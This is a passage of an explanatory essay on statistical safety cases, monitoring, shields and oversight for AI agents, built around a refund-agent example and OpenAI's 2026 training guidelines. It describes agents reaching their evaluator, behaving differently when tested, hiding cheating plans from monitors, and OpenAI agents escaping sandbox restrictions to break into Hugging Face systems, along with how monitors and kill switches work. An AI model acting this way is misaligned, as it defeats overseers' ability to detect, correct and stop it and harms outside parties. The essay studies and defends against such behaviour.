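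Users may also adapt to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes an autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the safety record would no longer apply. Customers might similarly discover that version 8 grants almost any claim containing the words "arrived broken" and start using them. The paired test can't reveal this in advance. Version 7 serves the customers during that test, so even a very large sample contains only requests from people who have dealt with version 7.

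A weaker guarantee still holds if the engineers can limit the size of the shift. One measure of the shift is the total variation distance, d, which is the largest difference between any set of cases' probability in the old population and its probability in the new one. An error rate can rise by at most d, because at worst a share d of all cases is replaced, with cases that the agent gets wrong taking the place of cases that it gets right. Another measure is the largest factor, c, by which any kind of case becomes more common. An error rate can grow at most c-fold, for the same reason that a new policy's harm was limited to three times that of a safe one.

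Suppose the strike doubles missing-parcel requests from 100 to 200 in every 1,000 and changes nothing else about the requests. Then d is 0.10 and c is 2. Before the strike, the shop had evidence for two limits:

| Limit before the strike | Limit after the strike, from d | Limit after the strike, from c |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions: 13.9% | 23.9% | 27.8% |
| Disclosures: 0.01% | 10.01% | 0.02% |

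For wrong decisions, d gives a tighter limit than c. It gives no useful limit on disclosures, because the added requests could all be ones that provoke a disclosure. With the factor c, the disclosure limit is 2 in 10,000, which the shop might still accept. Neither measure is enough to prove the 15% limit on wrong decisions in the three-line safety case, although the agent's actual error rate in this example rises only to 15%.

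Guarantees that compare two versions weaken more, because the difference in score on a request ranges from −1 to 1 and its average can fall by 2d. If version 8 was at most one percentage point worse than version 7 before the strike, the bound allows it to be 21 points worse afterwards.

The distance d also covers changes in the right answers if the engineers treat each request and its right answer as one case. A new rule that changes the right answer to 4% of requests can then lower accuracy by at most four percentage points. The factor c has no finite value when a completely new kind of request appears, because that kind of request previously had a probability of zero.

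The proof doesn't supply d or c. The shop could use the largest month-to-month change in three years of records, but the records contain only the categories that someone thought to count, and the next strike may be longer. Retesting every month doesn't remove the problem either. Wu and colleagues warn that giving each time period its own error budget does not solve distribution shift, because each new distribution requires a new argument that the sample represents it. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that shift will occur, partly because the use of powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

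### When the score is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362, but the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark.

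Flawed tests distort a comparison when they affect one version more than the other. If a test rejects correct solutions from both the incumbent and the candidate, the problem never counts as a disagreement, and the developer only loses some information. But suppose both versions find correct solutions to 20 of the flawed problems, and the candidate saw the original solutions in training and reproduces small details that the tests require. The candidate then wins 20 disagreements. If the versions do equally well on everything else, the candidate scores four percentage points higher, and a sign test gives a p-value of about one in a million. That is low enough to pass even the twentieth test of a Statistical Gödel Machine, which has a significance level of 0.00012.

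The certificate would be valid, because the candidate does score higher on these 500 problems, but the candidate would be no better at programming. Wu and colleagues state that accounting for error budgets cannot fix a misspecified objective or contaminated test data. In their own image experiment, they compared digital fingerprints to keep the training and test images separate, and removed 77 suspect images. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every near-duplicate is gone.

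Human judges can introduce the same kind of error. Suppose versions 7 and 8 disagree on 10% of requests and version 8 is right in only four of every ten disagreements, so it is two percentage points less accurate. If its long, confident explanations persuade the staff to accept two of its six wrong decisions, the staff will count six wins out of ten, and version 8 can pass the sign test as an improvement. A larger test makes this wrong result more likely. Version 8 has about an 80% chance of passing with 1,500 requests and is almost sure to pass with 10,000.

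Judges who are merely inconsistent do less damage. Bensalem and colleagues separate out the part of a model's error that training cannot remove, such as the error that arises when two people label the same image differently. If experienced staff disagree about some refunds without favouring either version, their disagreement makes a real difference between the versions harder to detect but doesn't reverse it.

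The shop can check the score by having other staff rejudge a random sample of decisions without seeing the agent's explanations or knowing which version made each decision. The sample should include decisions that the first judges marked as right. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, which is a good place to look for tests that reject correct solutions. Tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to be found in problems that models usually pass.

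The measure can be less closely related to the harm than in these examples. Banerjee and Raju prove, under stated assumptions, that CENTRY, their system for monitoring and regulating AI risk, keeps risk within a budget. CENTRY infers how much risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model from how the AI system interacts with its environment, without observing harm directly. A developer who cited the theorem in a safety case would need separate evidence that the inferred values track the harm people suffer.

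### When the system can reach its evaluator

The statistical methods in earlier sections all assume that someone runs the declared test on the declared data. Wu and colleagues turn this into an explicit condition by placing four things in a "protected verification layer":

- the software that evaluates each candidate,
- access to the test data,
- the code that calculates the certificate,
- the record of how much of the error budget the developer has used.

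A self-improving system may propose changes to its model, its training procedure or the code it uses to do its task, but no change may bypass or rewrite the protected layer. A developer who wants to alter the layer needs a separate argument that the new rule is valid, because a certificate issued under the old rule doesn't authorise the change.

Before revealing a test's results, the developer must also permanently record the share of the error budget that the test will use. If the candidate passes, the developer confirms that the version they install is the one they tested. In the image experiment, the next round of training started from a model whose fingerprint matched that of the accepted model. Wu and colleagues think ordinary software tools are enough for all this.

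The layer can fail without anyone attacking it. Suppose the total budget is 0.05, with 0.025 for the first test and less for each later one. If a server restart before each test deletes the record of earlier tests, every test gets 0.025. Over twenty tests the shares add up to 0.5, ten times the total that the proof allows, yet each test report looks normal on its own.

Capable agents may also gain access to the evaluator on their own. Suppose the engineers test version 8 on a computer that is supposed to be isolated, but version 8 finds an open connection to the server that scores it and reads the scoring rules. The assumption that failed is that the computer was isolated, and a better statistical test would not help. Even if nobody alters a result, knowing the scoring rules can undermine the evaluation by helping an agent exploit flaws like those in the SWE-bench tests.

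A small distribution shift weakens a guarantee slightly, but a breach of the verification layer can remove it entirely, because the test no longer follows the rule for which the engineers calculated the error probability. If the access logs show that the agent reached only part of the data, the engineers might discard that part. They would have to decide what to discard using only the logs, without looking at the scores. Repairing the layer and repeating the test on new requests is usually safer.

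Formal verification works well for protecting the evaluator, because most of the layer is ordinary software. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, formal proofs can ensure that an agent operates only within approved systems and that access controls strictly govern what a process may read or write. Such a proof would not rule out an employee pasting test answers into the agent's instructions.

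### When the system behaves differently under test

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an evaluation-aware agent as one whose actions depend on a cue that carries information about the evaluation. Its policy is π(a | h, z), where a is the action, h is everything that has happened so far and z is the cue. The mutual information between the cue and the evaluation, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, must be greater than zero. The cue doesn't have to identify a test with certainty. For the refund agent, it might be enough that test messages contain fewer spelling mistakes than real ones.

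This definition covers two kinds of agent. A fragile agent has adapted too closely to the tidy requests used in tests and does worse on messy ones. A strategic agent behaves differently depending on whether it appears to be in a test. More varied training data might fix the first problem but may not fix the second. Yet *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* treats the two as indistinguishable from behaviour within the evaluation, so developers can't determine from the test results which one they have.

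The GPT-6.2 system card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. But counting visible signs may underestimate evaluation awareness, since a model can respond to a cue that it is being tested without mentioning the cue.

More test data don't solve the problem. Suppose one version of the refund agent discloses data on 1 request in 100,000, both in tests and with customers. A second version has the same rate in tests but discloses data on 1 request in 1,000 with customers. Both versions have the same probability of producing any given test result, so a reviewer who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after a million clean test requests.

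A test request provides evidence about behaviour in use only if the agent doesn't recognise it as a test. If the agent mistakes 1% of test requests for real ones, a test of 30,000 requests contains about 300 on which it behaves as it would with customers. By the 3/n rule, a clean result then supports a limit of 1 disclosure in 100 requests. If the agent recognised none of the tests, the limit would be 1 in 10,000. The shop doesn't know how often the agent is mistaken, and if it never is, a test ten times as large adds no evidence. Making the tests harder to recognise is therefore a better use of effort than running more of them.

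The paired test on live traffic has an advantage here because version 8 receives exactly the messages that customers send to version 7, so the first message can't reveal that version 8's decision won't count. This works well for refunds that the agent decides in one step. But if version 8 asks for a photograph, no customer will answer, because the shop sends out only version 7's messages. From then on, the conversation differs from a real one.

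Dalrymple and colleagues argue that empirical testing has a basic weakness, because it struggles to rule out a system that detects features found only in the test environment. They also mention work showing that someone could plant a trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. A proof that covers every possible input avoids both problems, because any cue or trigger is part of some input. For example, the shop's payment block stops a refund of 201 euros whether or not the agent has recognised that it is being tested.

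### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs of this kind from lines of code to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves either that the system meets the specification in the world model or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit. For the refund agent, the specification might be that no customer's data ever reaches another person. The world model would have to describe which records the agent can load, what its replies contain and who reads them.

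Proponents of provable guarantees argue that testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Proponents compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

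The verifier can also account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 per request, the refund agent would meet its specification throughout a day of 1,000 requests with probability at least 90%. Over a month, this lower bound falls to 5%. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely accurate model, and somebody has to justify ε with evidence from the real world.

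People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them, which avoids predicting what each person will do. A larger set makes the assumption more credible but the proof harder. If the set for the refund agent's customers included every message a person could write, the engineers would again have to prove something about a large neural network for all inputs.

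In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to convincing others that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer developers to spend that time working out directly what could go wrong. He adds that even small language models are too large for verification tools. A verifier might simplify the task by treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he considers conclusions reached that way irrelevant to the real model. He supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims about it.

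Experience with conventional systems supports the main part of his objection. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish between checking that a program meets its specification and checking that its requirements would make it safe in its environment. The first check can in principle be perfect, but the second relies on assumptions about the environment, and identifying these is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the project.

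Bensalem and colleagues also want provable guarantees but set a lower target. They think the environment is too uncertain to guarantee in practice that failures never occur, and they find no practical methods for proving tight limits on the probability of failure. They instead propose a statistical guarantee that, with probability above 1 − δ, the error rate over the cases met in use is at most ε. They would run the AI model alongside a monitor that sorts past decisions into groups of similar cases, some good and some bad. The monitor accepts a new decision if it resembles the good ones and rejects it if it resembles the bad ones. One bound limits the errors within each group, and another limits how often the monitor misjudges whether a new case belongs to a known group. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work, so the guarantee is still incomplete.

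Supporters of guaranteed safe AI now largely agree with the critics about where the difficulty lies. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that as automated proof expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then examine carefully. Anyone who receives a proof also needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using.

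The programme has also changed its aims. It originally sought to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and the programme's applied work is starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple names a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. He argues that an AI system that writes software will find a proof checker much harder to game than a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases. A firewall suits the method because its specification concerns data passing between computers, so the proof needs no model of human behaviour.

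When a safety case states its assumptions explicitly, a reviewer can reject it for a specific reason and the developer knows what evidence to look for. But an explicit assumption may still be impossible to check. For example, no quantity of ordinary test results can confirm that an agent behaves in tests as it does with customers. The critics are right that a proof does not make such an assumption easier to establish. Developers gain most from formal methods where they can prove a property that makes the assumption unnecessary.

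*AI Security Priorities* takes a similar middle position, arguing that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure a substantial part of the vulnerable components, and that AI coding agents may make it cheap enough to use widely. The refund shop could apply it to the code that fetches customer records, and prove that the agent can load only the logged-in account's records. The agent then couldn't disclose another account's records from the database, even if it behaved differently outside tests. The proof would still assume that the person logged in is the account holder, which is false when someone logs in with a stolen password.

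## Combining a guarantee with oversight, monitoring and limits on deployment

Some assumptions behind a proof stay uncertain even after careful review before release. For example, the shop can't know how customers will adapt to version 8. It can add other protections around the agent, each supporting a different step of the safety case. Monitoring tests whether an assumption still holds. Staff who review decisions supply the correct answers that monitoring needs, and they catch some individual errors. Limiting deployment, such as by giving version 8 only some of the requests, caps the damage if the guarantee is wrong. The shop also keeps version 7 ready to take over if monitoring raises an alarm.

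Suppose version 8 discloses customer data on 1 request in 1,000. If it handles all 1,000 daily requests and the shop takes three days to notice and switch back, the shop should expect three disclosures. If version 8 handles only 5% of requests, or 50 a day, the expected number falls to 0.15. This assumes the shop still takes three days to notice and switch back, which depends on how it finds out.

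### Monitoring the error rate

Repeating an ordinary statistical test every day produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* by simulating 1,000 streams of data. When they checked a standard confidence bound with a 10% error probability once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it gave false alarms in no more than 10% of streams. When they checked it again each time new data arrived, that share soon passed 10%.

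Their own monitor works as follows:

1. Before release, the engineers use a test sample to calculate an upper limit, U, on the model's error rate.
2. They choose a tolerance, ε, for the increase they are willing to ignore.
3. After release, they calculate a lower limit, L, on the error rate so far, and update it as correct answers arrive. They use a type of bound that stays valid however often they look.
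4. The monitor raises an alarm when L is above U + ε.

If the error rate has not risen by more than ε, an alarm can occur only if one of the two limits is wrong. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The choice of bound affects which changes the monitor can detect. The staff review found 100 wrong decisions in 1,000, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a U of 14.3%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the error rate is above 16.3%, so it would almost certainly miss the postal strike that raised the rate to 15%. An exact binomial bound gives a U of about 12% and an alarm level of 14%, which is below the error rate during the strike. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed alarm level, and the shop could use 15%, the limit in its safety case.

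In one experiment, they trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise the error rate by the ten percentage points they were testing for. Shifting and distorting the whole image did, although to a person this looked like the mildest change. In a second experiment, only the densest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that responds to any change in the images would have raised alarms for the harmless distortions too.

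### False alarms and delay

The shop can also use an e-value like those for testing updates to monitor a fixed limit. Suppose staff review 50 randomly chosen decisions a day. The shop multiplies the e-value by 4/3 for each wrong decision and by 16/17 for each right one. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average factor is 0.15 × 4/3 + 0.85 × 16/17 = 1, so the e-value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

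If the error rate is 20% from the start, the e-value reaches 20 after about 350 reviews on average, or one week. At 30%, it takes about 70 reviews. At 17%, these factors shrink the e-value, and even with the best factors for that rate, the shop would need about 2,000 reviews, or 40 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) likewise shows that the expected delay of a related method shortens as the shift becomes more harmful.

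A change that comes later takes longer to detect. If version 8 gets 10% of its decisions wrong for the first 20 days, the e-value falls to less than one hundred-billionth. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the monitor needs another 3,200 reviews, or 64 days, to raise the alarm, because the e-value has to climb back from that low level.

The shop can avoid this by starting a new test at every review and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. With so many tests, a false alarm will probably happen eventually, so the shop controls the average time before one. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result that this average is at least 1/δ observations if each test has an error probability of δ. With δ at 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 reviews, less than half a day's work. To guarantee an average of at least a year, or 18,250 reviews, the shop must wait for an e-value of 18,250 before raising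 an alarm. Detecting a jump in the error rate to 20% then takes about 1,100 reviews, or 22 days. In that time the agent makes about 1,100 more wrong decisions than the 15% limit allows, which can cost up to 220,000 euros. If staff reviewed 200 decisions a day, the delay would fall to about six days with the same limit on false alarms.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the agent is safe. An alarm requires strong evidence of harm, so a monitor with very little data almost never raises one. For its safety case, the shop should also require regular evidence that the error rate is within the limit. For example, it could repeat the review of 1,000 decisions every 20 days and withdraw version 8 if the resulting upper limit on its error rate exceeds 15%.

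### Monitoring with few correct answers

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needs correct answers for at least some cases, although these may arrive late. Staff can judge a refund the same day, but if the shop scores decisions by whether the customer orders again within three months, every alarm will be at least three months late.

Some monitors test for any change in the data instead. A conformal test martingale is a running measure of evidence that new cases are no longer exchangeable with earlier ones. It is much like an e-value. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that it can raise an alarm when performance hasn't suffered. If gift returns increase every January and the agent handles them well, the shop gains nothing from the alarm.

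*WATCH* (2025) uses a weighted form of these martingales to monitor deployed AI systems. The weights can account for an expected change in the mix of cases, so a rise in gift returns need not cause an alarm by itself. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the error rate instead. Prediction-powered methods use a model to judge many cases, and a smaller number of correct answers to estimate and remove that model's bias. For the refund agent, an automatic checker could judge all 1,000 decisions a day while staff judged 50 of them.

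### How far human reviewers can be trusted

If staff read every reply before the agent sends it and catch nine disclosures out of ten, the rate falls from one a day to one every ten days. The shop has to measure this catch rate directly, because a reviewer's overall accuracy is almost no guide to it. When 1 reply in 10,000 contains a disclosure, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time and catches no disclosures. The shop can measure the catch rate by mixing planted disclosures into the replies. If staff catch all of 29 planted cases, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of cases like those, but real disclosures may be harder to spot.

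Errors in the reviews also weaken monitoring. Suppose version 8 is wrong on 20% of requests, but staff notice only two thirds of its mistakes. The recorded error rate is then 13.3%, so a monitor with a limit of 15% will almost never raise an alarm, even with unlimited reviews.

Reviewers who look only at the outcome will miss some failures. Huang (2026) examined recorded runs of an agent that does customer service for a telephone company in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*. In one run, the agent read that the contract for a line had ended but restored the line anyway, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. In another, it read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold them more data on the grounds that they had run out. To notice either mistake, a reviewer needs the full record of the run, including what the agent had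 read.

Reviewers can also find a problem without anyone acting on it. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security reports seriously. The episode shows that a safety case can't count a warning as protection unless someone has the authority and the incentive to respond, though it doesn't measure how accurate reviewers are.

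A rule that stops the system by default reduces this problem. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the shop adopted a similar rule, requests would go to version 7 whenever nobody dealt with an alert in time.

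### Staged release and fallback

Limiting version 8 to 5% of requests reduced the expected disclosures from three to 0.15 because detection took three days in both cases. Detection time could stay the same if an engineer needed three days to find a fault in the code. If the shop instead learns of the problem from the disclosures themselves, sending less traffic to version 8 also slows detection.

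Suppose the shop monitors disclosures with an e-value, multiplying it by 10 for each disclosure and by about 0.9991 for each clean reply. These factors come from comparing a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the permitted 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the e-value reaches 20 after about three disclosures on average. This takes about three days with all the traffic. It takes nearly two months with 5% of the traffic, but the expected number of disclosures is still about three.

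To limit the damage in that situation, the shop has to limit how many requests version 8 may handle before someone decides whether to continue. A trial with 5% of requests for 30 days covers 1,500 requests, so even a version that discloses data on 1 request in 1,000 would cause only 1.5 disclosures on average. But a trial of this size with no disclosures would be weak evidence for a full release, because by the 3/n rule the disclosure rate could still be 1 in 500, which would mean two disclosures a day at full traffic. The evidence for a wider release would have to come mainly from larger tests, or from software that prevents disclosures.

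The shop can first run version 8 in shadow mode, where it processes live requests but its decisions have no effect. The paired test already works this way. Herd and colleagues describe shadow mode as one way to collect field data safely. Another is a safety envelope, which lets the component act within limits that prevent harm. The payment block is a safety envelope for refunds, although it still allows losses of up to 200 euros.

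A staged release can reveal failures that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concludes that tests are most useful when they match the cases and the length of the tasks in real use. A model that works for hours has many more chances to take an unwanted action than one that answers a single question.

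The shop also needs evidence that the fallback, version 7, still works with the current order database and is accurate enough on current requests. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, version 7 may grant the same outdated refunds as version 8. In that case switching back would not help, and staff would have to take over those requests until the engineers corrected the agent. The shop needs to know in advance how many requests staff could handle.

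### Shields

A shield is a rule or program that prevents an agent from taking actions outside a permitted set. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the shield replaces the agent's chosen action with a permitted one only when the chosen action is outside that set. The payment block is a very simple shield.

For more complicated tasks, the engineers have to work out which actions are safe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this using the same kind of records as SPIBB, the method that changes the incumbent's behaviour only where the records are plentiful. They point out that SPIBB assumes the incumbent is safe and gives no limit on how often the new policy reaches an unsafe state. Their method adds such a limit:

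1. The engineers list the unsafe states, such as "another customer's data disclosed", and the target states, such as "request settled". They also need to know which transitions between states are possible.
2. They use the records to calculate an interval for the probability of each possible transition.
3. For every action in every state, they calculate the probability of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. They use the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and assume that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards.
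4. The shield permits only actions for which this probability reaches a chosen threshold.
5. SPIBB then looks for a better policy among the permitted actions.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin on each side of an estimated transition probability, based on the records of that transition's starting state and action. The engineers divide the total error probability by the number of possible transitions, then halve the result because each interval has two sides. With high probability, all the intervals contain the true values, and the calculated safety limits then hold for the real task.

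Suppose version 7 has loaded a customer's full order history 1,000 times in some state, and this has never led directly to a disclosure. With 100 possible transitions and a total error probability of 5%, the margin is 6.4 percentage points. If the shield requires a 99% chance of settling the request without a disclosure, it blocks the action. Permitting the action would take about 41,000 records with no direct disclosure, or about 415 million if the threshold were 99.99%.

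Knowing which transitions are possible helps far more. If the shop has proved that the agent can load only the logged-in account's records, and the customer really is the account holder, that action cannot lead to "another customer's data disclosed". The probability of that transition is then exactly zero, and the shield can permit the action without any data on its safety.

The shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken. If it permits a 1% risk at each of ten steps, the total risk can reach 9.6%. Galesloot and colleagues accept this to keep the calculation manageable. The shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases on their four test problems. It also improved average and worst-case performance, particularly when there were few records.

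*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates the shield as the agent collects new data. The agent may have to try a blocked action to learn whether it is safe, so safety and exploration conflict.

Huang describes the limits of a similar protection, a gate that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The gate can enforce a prohibition in every run if every relevant action passes through it and the information it checks is still current when the action takes place. But it can only refuse actions, so it could stop the refund agent from paying 201 euros but couldn't make the agent pay a customer who is owed 50.

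### When protections fail together

Suppose the shop judges that there is a 5% chance that version 8 fails to meet its guarantee, and a 10% chance that the monitor misses such a failure. The chance of an undetected failure is

P(guarantee fails) × P(monitor misses it, given that the guarantee fails).

If a guarantee has a 5% chance of failing and a monitor has a 10% chance of missing the failure, the chance of an undetected failure is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, provided the two are independent. If whatever makes the guarantee fail also makes the monitor miss the failure, the chance is 5% and the monitor provides no protection.

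Even an unlikely shared cause can account for most of the risk of an undetected failure. Suppose that 1 percentage point of the 5% comes from staff misjudging version 8's decisions in a way that misleads both the test and the monitor. The remaining 4% comes from causes that the monitor misses one time in ten. The chance of an undetected failure is then 1% + 0.4% = 1.4%, nearly three times what it would be if the protections were independent. Reducing the monitor's ordinary miss rate from 10% to zero would lower the total only to 1%.

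The refund agent has several possible shared causes:

| Shared cause | Effect on the guarantee | Effect on the other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | The test contains no claims about long-lost parcels | The engineers calibrate the automatic checker on the same requests |
| Same labels | Staff apply an outdated return period when they judge the test | The monitor uses the same staff's judgements |
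| Reviewers who defer to the agent | Staff accept confident explanations of wrong decisions | They approve the agent's replies to customers for the same reason |
| Same model | Version 8 does not treat an order number as personal data | A checker built on the same model ignores it too |
| Same deadline | The engineers shorten the test | They postpone the monitoring |

In Huang's study, the benchmark marked 231 of 456 runs as failures. A monitor that predicts failure from the first part of a run also flagged 161 of these. If the two had flagged runs independently, the overlap would have been about 93. Huang attributes the extra overlap to shared labels, so it doesn't independently confirm that those runs were failures.

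Other methods found failures that the benchmark had missed. Adding a check of the company's rules raised the number of flagged runs from 231 to 391. Adding a check of the agent's reasons then raised it to 401, and adding the monitor raised it to 407. Huang does not treat the remaining 49 runs as compliant, because all of these methods may have missed the same failure.

The shop can reduce the overlap by using protections that rely on different facts. The payment block depends only on the amount, so it works even when staff and agent agree on a wrong decision. Customer complaints provide evidence that doesn't pass through the original reviewers. The shop can also plant the kinds of error that earlier tests failed to catch and count how many the monitor misses. That miss rate is closer to the conditional probability in the formula than one measured on ordinary mistakes.

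### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around the restrictions that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

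The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to make the model less likely to act against its developers' intentions. Containment limits what it can reach if it does so anyway, and monitoring helps people detect the attempt and respond. Developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. They should also repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

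Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes rules for how people oversee training. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate a safety case, the developer carries out a plan to pause all affected runs.

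These rules address some shared causes. The dissenting report puts the case before someone who didn't write it, and with the vetoes, persuading one executive isn't enough. But everyone involved works for the same company and has the same release schedule.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like developers to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. Attempts are more frequent than successful breaches, so counting them would give a monitor more data before any harm occurred.

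### OpenAI's account of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the balance of protections changes as a model moves towards release. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Models now train without live internet access. Once employees use a model for practical work, it can access more systems, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. A safety review precedes each new stage.

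OpenAI's monitoring works better when a model writes down its intentions, for example by stating in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. If training taught a model to cheat and also to leave the plan out of its reasoning, alignment and monitoring would fail together. The September guidelines are meant to prevent this by hiding the model's reasoning from the automatic graders used in training.

OpenAI has published details of its monitoring, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers first examine patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms from them so that they miss less. An AI reviewer then examines everything they flag and a random 5% of the rest, and an agent investigates suspicious cases. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the AI reviewer.

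OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through this system. The system produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is weak evidence about new kinds of attack, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying that incident. A real breach in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

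*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI built to stop models. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. After a stop order, output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code changes too often to hold critical protections. The shop's payment block sits outside the agent for a similar reason.

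The 35 seconds begin only when someone orders the stop. In the September breach, detection and the wait for a reviewer took up to 18 minutes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that a research program may keep running after it loses access to the model, and that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on false alerts.

OpenAI thus relies on tests, reviews, barriers and response times, none of which is a performance guarantee. It could derive a modest guarantee from its random 5% sample. If a review of 5,000 randomly chosen pieces of unflagged activity found nothing concerning, the 3/n rule would put the share of concerning activity among the unflagged at no more than 0.06%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to 60 missed cases per 100,000 pieces, and it assumes that the AI reviewer recognises every concerning case in the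 sample.

### Other developers and outside reviewers

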